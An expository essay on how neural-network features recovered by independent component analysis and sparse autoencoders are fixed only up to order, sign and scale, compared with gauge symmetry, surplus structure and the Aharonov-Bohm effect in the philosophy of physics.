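# Gauge symmetry, surplus structure and the order, sign and scale of neural network features

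## Features recovered up to order, sign and scale

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activation vector, which it passes to the next layer. In a large language model, this list has hundreds or thousands of entries for every token (a word or a piece of one), and people can seldom say what a single entry represents. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work internally, therefore treat the vector as a sum of features, each tied to some property of the input, such as the language of a text or the mention of a particular bridge.

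A sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient, can be written in different ways. The total stays the same if we reorder the features, reverse a vector's direction and the sign of its coefficient, or double the vector's length and halve the coefficient. This looks similar to a gauge transformation in physics, which changes a theory's variables but, on the usual view, not the physical situation. Whether we can learn anything about features from the comparison depends on exactly how much freedom there is in writing the sum, which statisticians have determined precisely.

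### Activations as weighted sums

Word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for individual words, gave early hints that features might be directions. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the hint into a definition. They call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

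x = a₁s₁(x) + a₂s₂(x) + … + aₙsₙ(x)

Here x is the activation vector, aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the coefficient sᵢ(x) is a number for how strongly feature i is present on this input. The product aᵢsᵢ(x) is the feature's contribution to x. If we make the directions the columns of a matrix A, called the dictionary, and put the coefficients in a vector s, we can write the sum of the contributions as x = As.

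*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model predicting the missing word "burglary" in a sentence about a muddy footprint and a broken window. On the linear picture, the model's activation vector at that point is the sum of a "muddy footprint" direction and a "broken window" direction, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present, plus other contributions. Only the addition is linear, so how strongly "muddy footprint" is present may depend on the text in an arbitrarily complicated way.

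The idea that networks represent things in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It is fairly plausible, since most of the arithmetic in a network consists of linear maps, but it doesn't settle which features there are. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the hypothesis alone does not guarantee that a particular dictionary is the only one that would work.

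The difficulty is easy to see. A researcher can record x for as many inputs as she likes, but she observes neither A nor s. Take any invertible matrix M. Then

As = (AM)(M⁻¹s)

so the dictionary AM with coefficients M⁻¹s rebuilds every activation vector just as well as the original pair. Since M can be nearly anything, x = As on its own tells her almost nothing about individual features. Everything depends on what she is prepared to assume about the coefficients.

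### Gaussian sources and the freedom to rotate

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone applied it to language models. If several people talk at once in a room with several microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, and the goal is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. In this literature, the coefficients are called sources and A is called the mixing matrix. The natural assumption is that the sources are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. Based on that assumption, Comon's method in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994) looks for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent of one another as possible.

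Whether this can succeed depends on identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Their example of a model that isn't identifiable is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and no number of tosses can distinguish them.

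Independent sources with a Gaussian (normal) distribution fail in a more damaging way. Let each source have mean zero and variance one. The joint probability density of s is then proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends on the length of s and on nothing else. A rotation Q leaves lengths alone, so the rotated sources Qs have exactly the distribution of s and are again independent. Now write

x = As = (AQᵀ)(Qs)

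where Qᵀ, the transpose of Q, undoes the rotation. The dictionary AQᵀ fits the data exactly as well as A does, for every rotation Q (and every reflection too).

Counting unknowns gives the same result. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully determined by its variances and covariances. In two dimensions these are three numbers, but A has four entries, so one unknown, the angle of rotation, remains undetermined. Users of classical factor analysis, an older technique for explaining many measurements by a few hidden factors, have long dealt with the same ambiguity under the name factor rotation.

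If features could be recovered only up to rotation, anyone trying to interpret them would face a serious problem. Suppose one direction stood for French text and another for legal text. Rotating both by 30 degrees would produce two directions that each stood for a different mixture of French and law, and both pairs would fit the data equally well.

### Comon's theorem

Most distributions are not round, which makes it possible to find the right axes. Suppose two independent sources each take values spread evenly between −1 and 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. If the square is rotated by 30 degrees, the two coordinates are no longer independent, because near a corner the value of one limits the possible values of the other. The edges of the square show where the right axes lie, but a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle, so its shape cannot be used to find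 them.

Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state Comon's result as follows. Let x = As, where A is square and invertible and the sources are independent, with none of them constant. Then A is identifiable, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Spelled out, any other matrix B that produces the same data from independent sources has the form

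B = APD

where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns of A, and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which multiplies each column by a number. A negative number flips the column's sign. The sources change to match: the new ones are r = D⁻¹Pᵀs, so that Br = As.

The proof relies mainly on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are themselves independent, then any variable with a non-zero weight in both must be Gaussian. If B and r fit the data as well as A and s, then r = B⁻¹As, so each new source is a weighted sum of the old ones. The new sources are also independent of each other, so by the theorem a non-Gaussian source can enter only one of those sums. The single Gaussian source that Comon allows cannot enter two of them either, because it would be the only source they share and would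 make them correlated. Every old source therefore enters exactly one new source. There are as many new sources as old, and none can be zero, so each new source is a single old one times a number, and the two sets differ only by reordering and rescaling.

The argument fails when two sources are Gaussian. If s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussian sources with equal variance, then s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ are also independent, and one can replace the original pair with them without any detectable change in the data. The rest of the dictionary is still determined up to order, sign and scale.

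Comon's theorem assumes that the sources are independent. This is a strong assumption, and features of text surely violate it, since a text that mentions the Louvre is more likely than most to mention Paris. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that independence can be relaxed as far as pairwise mean independence, a weaker condition under which the value of one source does not shift the average of another. Paris and the Louvre would fail that condition too. For language models, the theorem is therefore best taken as describing the most that one can hope to recover by methods of this kind, and even then the order, sign and scale of the features remain undetermined.

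Assuming that quantities are independent cannot determine their order, sign or scale, because they remain independent when reordered, negated or measured in different units. Hyvärinen and colleagues call these indeterminacies "rather trivial" and add that people do not usually consider the arbitrary scale a problem.

Requiring every source to have variance one also reduces the freedom. Dividing a source by a number d divides its variance by d², so the only rescalings still allowed are d = 1 and d = −1. The remaining transformations are the signed permutations, which reorder the features and flip some of their signs. For n features there are 2ⁿ × n! of them, which gives eight for two features and 48 for three. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the unit variance as "a mere convention", and it adds no information about the sources, whose real variances remain unknown.

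### More features than dimensions

Comon's theorem requires a square matrix, with as many features as the activation vector has entries. Networks probably don't meet this condition. Elhage and colleagues showed that a layer in a small artificial network can represent more features than it has dimensions, such as five features in two dimensions, as long as each feature is rarely active. They called this superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable when few are active at once.

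With more columns than rows, A has no inverse, but the dictionary may still be unique. It is unique if the sources are independent, none is Gaussian, and no two columns of A lie along the same line. A single Gaussian source can break this uniqueness. Wang and Seigal give a two-dimensional example with the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), where the source on (1,1) is Gaussian. For suitable sources, a dictionary with (1,2) in place of (1,1) gives exactly the same data, although no reordering or rescaling turns one dictionary into the other. Such failures are rare in high dimensions. Wang and Seigal prove that a typical matrix with I rows (I at least 4) is identifiable if it has at most I(I − 1)/2 columns, which is 294,528 for an activation vector with 768 entries.

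Even perfect knowledge of A is not enough to determine the coefficients. With the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the vector x = (1,1) might be one unit of the third feature, one unit of each of the other two, or half a unit of all three. Choosing among these requires a further assumption, usually sparsity, which means preferring a description with few active features. In this case, that description uses only the feature with direction (1,1).

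A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, puts this preference into practice. It is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger one, and it has two parts. An encoder computes the coefficients from x, and a decoder multiplies them by the dictionary to rebuild x as closely as it can. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the formulas are

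sᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + a₁s₁(x) + … + aₙsₙ(x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, x̂ is the reconstruction, and training adjusts the vectors wᵢ, aᵢ and b and the numbers cᵢ. The aim of training is to make the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(s₁(x)‖a₁‖ + … + sₙ(x)‖aₙ‖)

The squared error is small when the reconstruction is accurate. The rest of the loss is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ, that pushes most coefficients to zero. The largest of the three dictionaries in that work had about 34 million features, but fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of its features responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

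The penalty includes the lengths ‖aᵢ‖ so that the freedom of scale can't be used to lower it. Without them, halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Another remedy is to fix every direction at length one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) does this in a TopK design, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. In the paper's experiments, k is 40, out of 4,096 features.

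Sparsity can replace the independence assumption in Comon's theorem, at least under ideal conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reviews the classical criterion, which uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different descriptions with m or fewer active features. If one did, subtracting one description from the other would give a combination of at most 2m columns that adds up to zero, which the spark rules out. The same paper cites a proof that a TopK autoencoder with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error has features that are unique up to permutation and scaling, as in Comon's theorem.

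In practice, autoencoders always leave some reconstruction error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that no method relying on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Dictionaries from separate training runs differ by more than order, sign and scale. Under ideal conditions, only those three differences would remain.

### The residual group

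The leftover transformations, which combine reorderings, sign flips and rescalings by non-zero numbers, form a group that we call the residual group. This means they include the transformation that does nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any member after another. A transformation g = PD in this group turns the pair (A, s) into (Ag, g⁻¹s) and leaves the product As unchanged for every input.

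The exact size of the symmetry group depends on the model. An autoencoder with ReLU never produces a negative coefficient, so one can't flip a direction and compensate by changing the sign of its coefficient. Chen and colleagues require non-negative coefficients for much the same reason, which leaves only reordering and rescaling by positive numbers. Nelson and colleagues allow negative coefficients in some of their models but fix the length of each direction, so their definition of an identifiable autoencoder requires agreement up to a signed permutation. This group is smaller, but for 4,096 features the number of signed permutations still has more than 14,000 digits.

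A case with two features in two dimensions is small enough to check by hand. Let the directions be a₁ = (2,0) and a₂ = (1,1), and let the coefficients on some input be 3 and −1. Then

x = 3·(2,0) − 1·(1,1) = (5,−1)

If we now swap the two features, flip the sign of a₂ and halve a₁, the coefficient −1 must become 1 and the coefficient 3 must become 6 to compensate.

| Description | Direction | Coefficient | Contribution |
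|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | 3 | (6, 0) |
| Original | (1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| Transformed | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| Transformed | (1, 0) | 6 | (6, 0) |

The contributions in the transformed description also add up to (5,−1). In the notation of Comon's theorem, P swaps the columns and D has −1 and ½ on its diagonal.

The orbit of a description is the set of all descriptions we can reach from it by transformations in the group. The orbit here has eight parts, one for each combination of order and signs, and within each part two positive scale factors can take any value. A quantity is invariant if it is the same everywhere on the orbit. The activation vector x is invariant, and so is the unordered pair of contributions, (6,0) and (−1,−1). Written as an ordered list, the contributions are only equivariant, meaning that they change in step with the transformation, so swapping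 the features just swaps the entries of the list. The number 3 is not invariant, because it becomes 6 when we choose a shorter vector for it to multiply.

Some ways of writing x are outside the orbit. For example, x can be written using the directions (1,0) and (0,1), with coefficients 5 and −1. Across inputs, these coefficients are 2s₁ + s₂ and s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the original coefficients. Because both contain s₂, they are correlated even if s₁ and s₂ are independent, so enough data would show that this description is a mixture. No amount of data of the same kind would show this for the transformed description in the table, because its coefficients are as independent as the original ones.

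Suppose two researchers study the same layer. One reports that its second feature points along (1,1) and is present on a given input to degree −1. The other reports that its first feature points along (−1,−1) and is present on that input to degree 1. They also disagree about whether the remaining feature has strength 3 or 6. Yet their reports give the same total for every activation vector the layer can produce. Which of these differences are differences in the network?

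## Gauge symmetry and surplus structure in physics

Nineteenth-century physicists had a similar disagreement about electricity. Their theory used quantities called potentials, which they could change throughout space without changing any forces. Some thought the potentials described a real physical state, and others wanted to get rid of them. The second group seemed to have won until 1959, when Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm predicted an effect on charged particles in a region where the electric and magnetic fields are zero.

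### Potentials and field strengths

The electrostatic potential, which Siméon Denis Poisson introduced in 1813, gives every point in space an amount of energy per unit of charge. A force acts on a charged particle only where the potential changes from place to place, just as a ball rolls because of the slope of a hill, not its height above sea level. If the potential is 9 volts at one point, 6 volts a metre further on and 3 volts a metre after that, it falls by 3 volts per metre. This rate is the strength of the electric field, the force on each unit of charge. Adding 100 volts to all three values doesn't change the rate.

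The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) recounts that James Clerk Maxwell, who developed the classical theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s, concluded that electric potential is "a mere scientific concept" and that we have no reason to think it denotes a physical state. He based this on an experiment of Michael Faraday's. If we charge the outside of a closed, hollow metal vessel, the potential of everything inside rises with that of the vessel. A wire running from the earth through a hole in the vessel would reveal that the potential inside differs from that of the ground. Without the wire, the rise has no effect on the objects inside, whereas a rise in temperature would have burned them.

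Magnetism requires a second potential, the vector potential, which is an arrow at every point. To find the magnetic field at some point, we go around a tiny loop there in small steps. We multiply the length of each step by the part of the arrow that lies along it, add up the results, and divide by the area of the loop. This gives the strength of the magnetic field through the loop.

We can now add the gradient of any smooth function α to the vector potential. At each point, the gradient is an arrow in the direction in which α rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. On the walk around the loop, the added arrows contribute the total change in α, which is zero because the walk ends where it started. The magnetic field is therefore unchanged, whichever function we choose.

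Physicists usually combine the two potentials into one object A with four components, one for time and three for the directions of space. The electric and magnetic fields together form the field strength F, which has six independent components:

F_μν = ∂_μ A_ν − ∂_ν A_μ

Here μ and ν each stand for time or one of the three directions, and ∂_μ is the rate of change along μ. If we replace A_μ by A_μ + ∂_μ α, the field strength becomes

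F_μν + ∂_μ ∂_ν α − ∂_ν ∂_μ α = F_μν

because the order in which we take two rates of change makes no difference.

For example, a uniform magnetic field of strength B that points out of a page with coordinates x and y has more than one vector potential. The potential (0, Bx) produces this field, since ∂ₓ(Bx) − ∂ᵧ(0) = B. The potential (−By, 0) also produces it, since ∂ₓ(0) − ∂ᵧ(−By) = B. At the point (1, 0), the first potential has length B and the second is zero. The first minus the second is (By, Bx), the gradient of Bxy.

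The change from A_μ to A_μ + ∂_μ α is the standard example of a gauge transformation. The name comes from Hermann Weyl, who tried in 1918 to unify gravity and electromagnetism in a theory where one could choose the length scale, or gauge, separately at every point. The attempt failed, but in 1928 he reused the mathematics for charged particles in quantum mechanics. Gauge transformations offer much more freedom than the residual group of a dictionary, because α can be any smooth function of space and time, while a feature has to be flipped or rescaled in the same way for every input.

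### Significant, surplus or scaffolding

Maxwell thought the vector potential described an "electrotonic" state of matter that Faraday had proposed, and he called it perhaps the fundamental quantity of the whole theory. His successors found it mostly a hindrance. Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz rewrote the theory without potentials, replacing the equation that derives the field strength from them with one that constrains the field strength directly. The new version was easier to use and had the same observable consequences. By the end of the nineteenth century, most physicists regarded the two versions as in some sense equivalent.

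The term "surplus structure" came much later. Redhead (1975), in *Symmetry in Intertheory Relations*, observes that physicists often represent a theory in a mathematical structure larger than they need. One part of the structure matches the theory exactly, and he calls the rest surplus structure. If we use the real numbers to count sheep, for instance, the fractions and negative numbers are surplus.

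Redhead thought that surplus structure could be useful, and that it could stop being surplus. Some physicists once regarded molecules as just symbols in the theory of heat, and changed their minds only when Einstein and Smoluchowski used molecules to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Redhead classified the familiar gauge transformations of electromagnetism as symmetries that redescribe the same event at the same location, and so affect only the surplus structure. But he pointed out that requiring gauge invariance limits how a charged particle can interact with an electromagnetic field.

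Philosophers now divide interpretations of the potential into roughly three camps. One camp holds that the potential describes a quantity in the world and that the theory would lose something important without it. This is the most literal reading, since a field normally assigns a property to each point. Its main problem is that it implies facts no one could discover. It also makes the theory indeterministic. It is even hard to say what it means for the potential at a given point not to be zero, because every value plays the same role in the theory as infinitely many others.

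On the surplus reading, the potential is an unnecessary part of what the theory asserts. Defenders of this reading must explain why physicists keep relying on something unnecessary, and Redhead himself later complained that it gives mathematics a "mysterious, even mystical" role in physics. On the scaffolding reading, the potential is not part of the theory's content, and textbooks use potentials as they use Latin letters and base ten. Defenders of this reading should be able to state the theory without potentials, as Heaviside and Hertz did for Maxwell's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers prefer one of these two readings to the significant reading, but no potential-free version of modern gauge theories has won general acceptance.

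### The Aharonov-Bohm effect

The reason is an experiment with a beam of electrons. In the ordinary version, the electrons pass through two slits in a barrier and form bright and dark bands on a screen. Quantum mechanics describes what travels along each route as a wave. The wave has a phase, which we can picture as a clock hand that turns along the way. Bright bands appear where the hands from the two routes point the same way, and dark bands where they point in opposite directions.

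Aharonov and Bohm imagined a long coil of wire between the slits, with a shield that keeps the electrons out. If the coil is infinitely long, a current through it produces a magnetic field only inside the coil, so the field strength is zero everywhere the electrons can go.

The vector potential outside the coil is not zero. Its sum around any loop that encloses the coil once equals the flux Φ, the total magnetic field passing through the loop. On a circle of radius r around the coil, for example, the potential points along the circle and has length Φ/2πr. Adding the gradient of a smooth function α cannot cancel the potential all the way around, because α would have to fall by Φ on each circuit and so have two different values at the starting point.

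As an electron wave travels along a route, its hand turns by an extra angle equal to the sum of the vector potential along that route (in units that absorb the electron's charge). This angle depends on the gauge, because adding the gradient of α to the potential changes the angle by the value of α at the screen minus its value at the source. Both routes start at the source and end at the same point on the screen, so both angles change by the same amount and their difference stays the same. That difference is the sum of the potential around a closed loop, out along one route and back along the other, so it equals Φ.

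The pattern should therefore shift when the current changes, although the field strength along both routes remains zero. If Φ is π, half a turn, the bright bands appear where the dark ones were. The field strength outside the coil is the same for every current, so a description of that region that uses only field strength can't explain the shift.

Experimenters have reported the effect since 1960. But real coils are finite and real shields are imperfect, so philosophers disagree about what counts as a realisation of the original set-up. Belot (1998), in *Understanding Electromagnetism*, asks a more basic question, which is how a quantum effect can teach us anything about the meaning of Maxwell's theory when quantum theory and Maxwell's theory are both false. One can also deny that the cause has to be outside the coil, since the magnetic field inside changes with the current and perhaps acts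 on the electrons from a distance.

Richard Feynman preferred to call the vector potential real. By a real field he meant whatever one must specify at a particle's position to determine its motion, and in the Aharonov-Bohm effect that seems to be the potential. But the effect doesn't help to decide between two potentials that differ by a gauge transformation, because they produce the same phase shift. *The Aharonov-Bohm effect* (2025) notes that the total phase shift is gauge-invariant, so the effect is compatible with granting physical significance only to gauge-invariant quantities.

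Many philosophers who want to avoid potentials therefore turn to loops. For every closed loop γ, they take the phase factor

exp(i ∮ A_μ dx^μ)

where the integral is the sum of the potential around the loop. A gauge transformation adds only the total change in α around the loop, which is zero. The phase factor is the same for Φ and Φ + 2π, which is as it should be, since a full extra turn leaves the hand where it was and the pattern unchanged. Together, the phase factors of all loops contain everything needed to predict the shift, and no arbitrary choice of gauge. Richard Healey is the best-known defender of the view that they, and not the potentials, are what the theory is about.

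### The price in separability

A theory is separable if the states of a region's parts together determine the state of the whole region. The field strength and the potential meet this condition, but phase factors don't. If we know the field strength or the potential at every point of two overlapping regions, we know it at every point of their union.

A ring around the coil can be divided into two C-shaped pieces, U and V, which overlap at both ends. No loop inside either piece goes around the coil, so every such loop has a phase factor of 1, whatever the current. A loop that goes once around the coil passes through both pieces, and its phase factor is −1 if Φ is π and 1 if Φ is zero. All the phase factors within U and within V together therefore do not determine the state of the ring.

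This is a form of holism, and philosophers differ over how much it counts against the loop view. *Geometries of Quantum Field Theories* (2026), a physics book that calls gauge symmetry a redundancy, says that one can describe the Aharonov-Bohm effect entirely in gauge-invariant terms, but only non-locally. On this view, physicists keep the gauge field partly because it lets them write the theory in a local form.

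John Dougherty and others have proposed a way to have both gauge invariance and separability. One gauge transformation can make the potential zero in U, and another can make it zero in V. We can choose the functions that define these transformations so that they agree where U and V overlap on one side of the coil. They then differ by the constant Φ in the overlap on the other side. Because a constant has no gradient, this difference doesn't show up in either potential, but it is the number we were missing. If there is a fact about which gauge transformation connects the two pieces at each overlap, the pieces and their connections determine the state of the ring.

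### Choosing a gauge

In practice, physicists often don't try to eliminate the freedom. They fix the gauge, which means adopting a condition that only some of the equivalent potentials satisfy. The Coulomb condition is

∂₁A₁ + ∂₂A₂ + ∂₃A₃ = 0

where 1, 2 and 3 are the directions of space. Take the potential (0, Bx) from the earlier example and add the gradient of x²/2. The result, (x, Bx), describes the same magnetic field but breaks the condition, because ∂ₓ(x) is 1. Subtracting the gradient again restores it.

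The potential (−By, 0) also satisfies the condition, so the condition alone leaves a choice open. To single out one potential, physicists also require α to vanish at great distances, which rules out the function Bxy. Fixing the length of every feature direction at one also leaves a choice open, because it removes the freedom of scale but each direction can still point either way.

Maxwell argued for the Coulomb condition on physical grounds, since it made the vector potential behave like an incompressible fluid. It has an odd consequence. The electrostatic potential at any moment then depends on where all the charges in the universe are at that same moment, as if their influence were instantaneous. George Francis FitzGerald proposed replacing it with what physicists now call the Lorenz condition,

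∂^μ A_μ = 0

which also includes the rate of change in time (the upper index indicates a sign convention for combining time with space). Under this condition, waves in the potential travel at the speed of light. Yet both conditions lead to the same field strengths and the same phase factors, so no measurement could show that one of them is true. The instantaneous influence comes from the choice of gauge.

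Some philosophers nevertheless think that one gauge describes the potential as it really is. *The Aharonov-Bohm effect* lists defenders of the Coulomb, Lorenz and unitary gauges. A preferred gauge would make the potential an ordinary field with a definite value at every point. These philosophers disagree about which gauge is the right one, however, and no experiment can settle the matter, so the choice has to rest on other considerations, such as locality.

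Gauge fixing is more pressing in quantum field theory, where physicists calculate predictions by summing over all possible values of the fields. In a gauge theory, this sum gives each contribution an infinite weight. Adding a term based on either the Lorenz or the Coulomb condition makes the result finite, and both terms give the same predictions. The natural explanation is that the original sum counted each physical state infinitely many times, which would support the surplus and scaffolding readings. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the corrected sum still ranges over all potentials, rather than over one representative from each equivalent set. The added term also breaks the gauge invariance that helped physicists find the theory.

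### Excess structure and which maps count

So far, "surplus" has meant roughly that a theory contains more mathematics than it needs. *Understanding Gauge* (Weatherall, 2015) makes this precise by comparing two formulations of electromagnetism, one with field strengths and one with potentials. The paper treats a formulation as a collection of models, which are mathematical descriptions of possible situations, together with maps between models that preserve their structure. A map with an inverse of the same kind is an isomorphism, and the models it connects have the same structure. In both formulations, the maps are spacetime symmetries that carry one model's field strength, or potential, to the other's.

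Every model with a potential corresponds to exactly one model with a field strength. The potential formulation has excess structure if some map between field-strength models corresponds to no map between the potential models. (The full definition also requires that different maps between potential models stay different and that every field-strength model corresponds to some potential.) As an example, Weatherall compares a potential that is zero everywhere with one that is the gradient of a non-constant function ψ. Both give a field strength of zero, so they correspond to the same field-strength model, and the identity map takes that model to itself. No map connects the two potential models, because no symmetry of spacetime turns zero into something else, so whatever distinguishes the two potentials is excess structure.

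This suggests that we should suspect excess structure when two models of a theory represent exactly the same situations but are not isomorphic. Whether they are isomorphic depends on which maps we count as isomorphisms. If we add the gauge transformations to the maps of the potential formulation, the two potentials above become isomorphic, and there is no longer any excess structure.

Yang-Mills theories, which generalise electromagnetism and include the theories of the weak and strong nuclear forces, pass the test in their usual geometric form. For electromagnetism, that form attaches a circle of possible phases to every point of spacetime, together with a rule, called a connection, for comparing the phases at neighbouring points. We get a potential only when we mark a zero on each circle. A gauge transformation rotates the circles, by angles that can vary from point to point, and carries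 the connection along. This is an isomorphism of the whole object, so it leaves the structure unchanged. Other Yang-Mills theories replace the circle with a more complicated set of transformations, and the same argument applies. Weatherall therefore concludes that a theory can be a gauge theory in the physicist's sense without having excess structure.

Weatherall later corrected the published article's claim that the geometric and field-strength formulations are equivalent. Rotating every circle by the same angle leaves the connection unchanged, so the geometric formulation has a transformation that the field-strength formulation lacks. His conclusion about excess structure still holds. If anything, he writes, the geometric formulation seems to have less structure than the field-strength one.

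### Surplus structure that does necessary work

*Why surplus structure is not superfluous* (Nguyen, Teh and Wells, 2017) starts from the question of how gauge symmetry can be both redundant and essential. Physicists call it a redundancy, but many of them also say they can't write a local theory without it.

Their answer depends on a different idea of surplus. Suppose we agree that potentials related by a gauge transformation describe the same situation. We could then keep only the sets of equivalent potentials. Or we could keep the potentials together with all the gauge transformations between them, including those, such as adding a constant to α, that take a potential to itself. They call surplus whatever the second option contains beyond the first. In a single region without holes, this surplus makes no difference to which field strengths we can describe.

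Surplus structure matters when we build a large region out of small ones. Nguyen and colleagues require a theory to include the full range of field configurations that physicists use, including those on spaces with holes or on closed surfaces, and to let us construct each one by joining local pieces. Their main example is a sphere surrounding a Dirac monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole.

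Let the total flux out of the sphere be 2πn. A potential that covers the northern half must add up around the equator to the flux through that half, which is πn if the flux is evenly spread. A potential that covers the southern half must add up to −πn, because the same circuit runs the other way when seen from the south. No single potential can do both, so we need two, and at the equator they must differ by the gradient of a function that rises by 2πn on each circuit. The corresponding phase then turns n times. Since the phase must return to its starting value, n is a whole number, and it is the monopole's magnetic charge.

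If the only map from a potential were the identity, we could join the two halves only when the charge is zero. Nguyen and colleagues argue further that we need every gauge transformation, because with at most one between any two potentials we could build monopoles of only one charge. The ring around the coil supports this step better than the monopole does, since the difference between the monopole's two potentials already determines n. On the ring, we could make the potential zero in both pieces for every current, and the flux appeared only in the constants that connected them. If we recognised just one transformation from the zero potential to itself, we could not represent the flux.

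One can avoid the conclusion by denying that such configurations matter or that they consist of local pieces, but Nguyen and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with how physicists work. For instance, physicists make predictions using vortices in condensed matter, which belong to the same family of configurations as the monopole. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) similarly argues that reducing a theory to its apparently non-redundant part can lose global features, and gives the Aharonov-Bohm effect as an example.

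Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, reply that the apparent contradiction with Weatherall arises because the two sides use "surplus" for nearly opposite things. In their example, we represent directions on a map by vectors in a plane. If the plane has no lengths or angles, any non-zero vector can stand for north. If it has lengths and angles, and we use only vectors of length one, we can still choose any of them for north, but east must be one of the two vectors at right angles to it. If the plane comes with vectors already marked for both, no choice remains. Each step adds structure and leaves fewer choices. Having many equally good ways to represent the directions is therefore a sign of little structure, and we would have to add structure to remove them. *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (2025) likewise holds that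 the redundancy of a gauge theory need not indicate surplus structure.

A dictionary of features has excess structure in Weatherall's sense if we treat it as a matrix and count any two matrices with different entries as different descriptions of the network. The excess disappears if we count reorderings, sign flips and rescalings as isomorphisms, although we can still choose the features' order, signs and scales freely. The kind of surplus that Nguyen and colleagues defend is harder to find here because, as long as one dictionary covers all inputs, the same transformation applies to every input and there are no separate pieces to join.

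## The inference from symmetry to unreality

A person can know that the vector potential changes under gauge transformations and still consistently believe that it has one true value at every point, which nobody will ever find out. Many philosophers of physics think this belief is a mistake, and that anyone who still believes in absolute motion through space is making the same one. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, argues that the mistake is believing in something for which there could be no evidence, but getting from a symmetry to that conclusion requires further argument.

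### Absolute velocity

Newton held that space exists independently of the bodies in it. On this view, each body has an absolute velocity, which is its speed and direction through space itself. We will assume that his laws of motion and gravitation are the whole truth about how bodies move. These laws relate masses, distances and accelerations. Adding the same velocity to every body in the universe, which physicists call a uniform boost, changes none of these quantities. The laws therefore still hold after a boost, so the boost is a symmetry of the laws.

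Suppose two light bodies are moving along a line, 10 metres apart, the rear one at 3 metres per second and the front one at 5. After two seconds they are 14 metres apart. If we add 100 metres per second to both velocities, they are still 14 metres apart after two seconds. Distances and relative velocities are invariant under such boosts, while absolute velocities are variant.

Dasgupta's argument then runs as follows:

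1. Newton's laws are the complete laws of motion of our world.
2. Absolute velocity varies under the symmetries of these laws.
3. So absolute velocity is undetectable.
4. So absolute velocity is probably not real.

The same form fits other laws and other quantities. To see why absolute rest is undetectable, imagine a device meant to detect it. The device must display "at rest" when a body is at rest, and something visibly different when the body is moving. Suppose it correctly displays "at rest" for a resting body. Now consider a world exactly like ours, except that everything in it moves 5 miles per hour faster to the north. The body is moving in that world, but all relative positions are the same, including those of the parts of the display, so the display still reads "at rest". The laws hold in that world too, so the device really would behave this way, and its reading would be wrong.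 The same reasoning applies to any other device.

By the definition of a symmetry, velocities differ in the boosted world and the laws still hold there. But Read and Møller-Nielsen point out in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries* that Newton's equations alone don't guarantee that the boosted world would look the same to us. We also have to assume that the masses of bodies, and the forces on them, don't depend on absolute velocity, since otherwise a good set of scales might reveal it, and that people can't perceive absolute velocity directly, as if they had a speedometer in their visual field. These assumptions are safe, but they come from our general scientific knowledge.

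Dasgupta calls a quantity "undetectable" if the laws of physics rule out every way for it to affect our senses, however indirect. Electrons are detectable in this sense, because a particle accelerator can turn the presence of an electron into an image on a screen. The step from undetectable to unreal relies on a version of Occam's razor. Other things being equal, we should prefer theories without undetectable structure, because no observation could measure it.

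Other things were not equal for Newton. He knew that absolute velocity was undetectable, but he also knew that water in a spinning bucket climbs the sides, and he took this to show that acceleration is more than a change relative to other bodies. The only rival theory he knew made all motion relative to other bodies, and it seemed unable to explain the water. Dasgupta concludes that Newton was reasonable to believe in absolute velocity. That reason no longer applies, because we know about Galilean spacetime, in which bodies have absolute acceleration but no absolute velocity.

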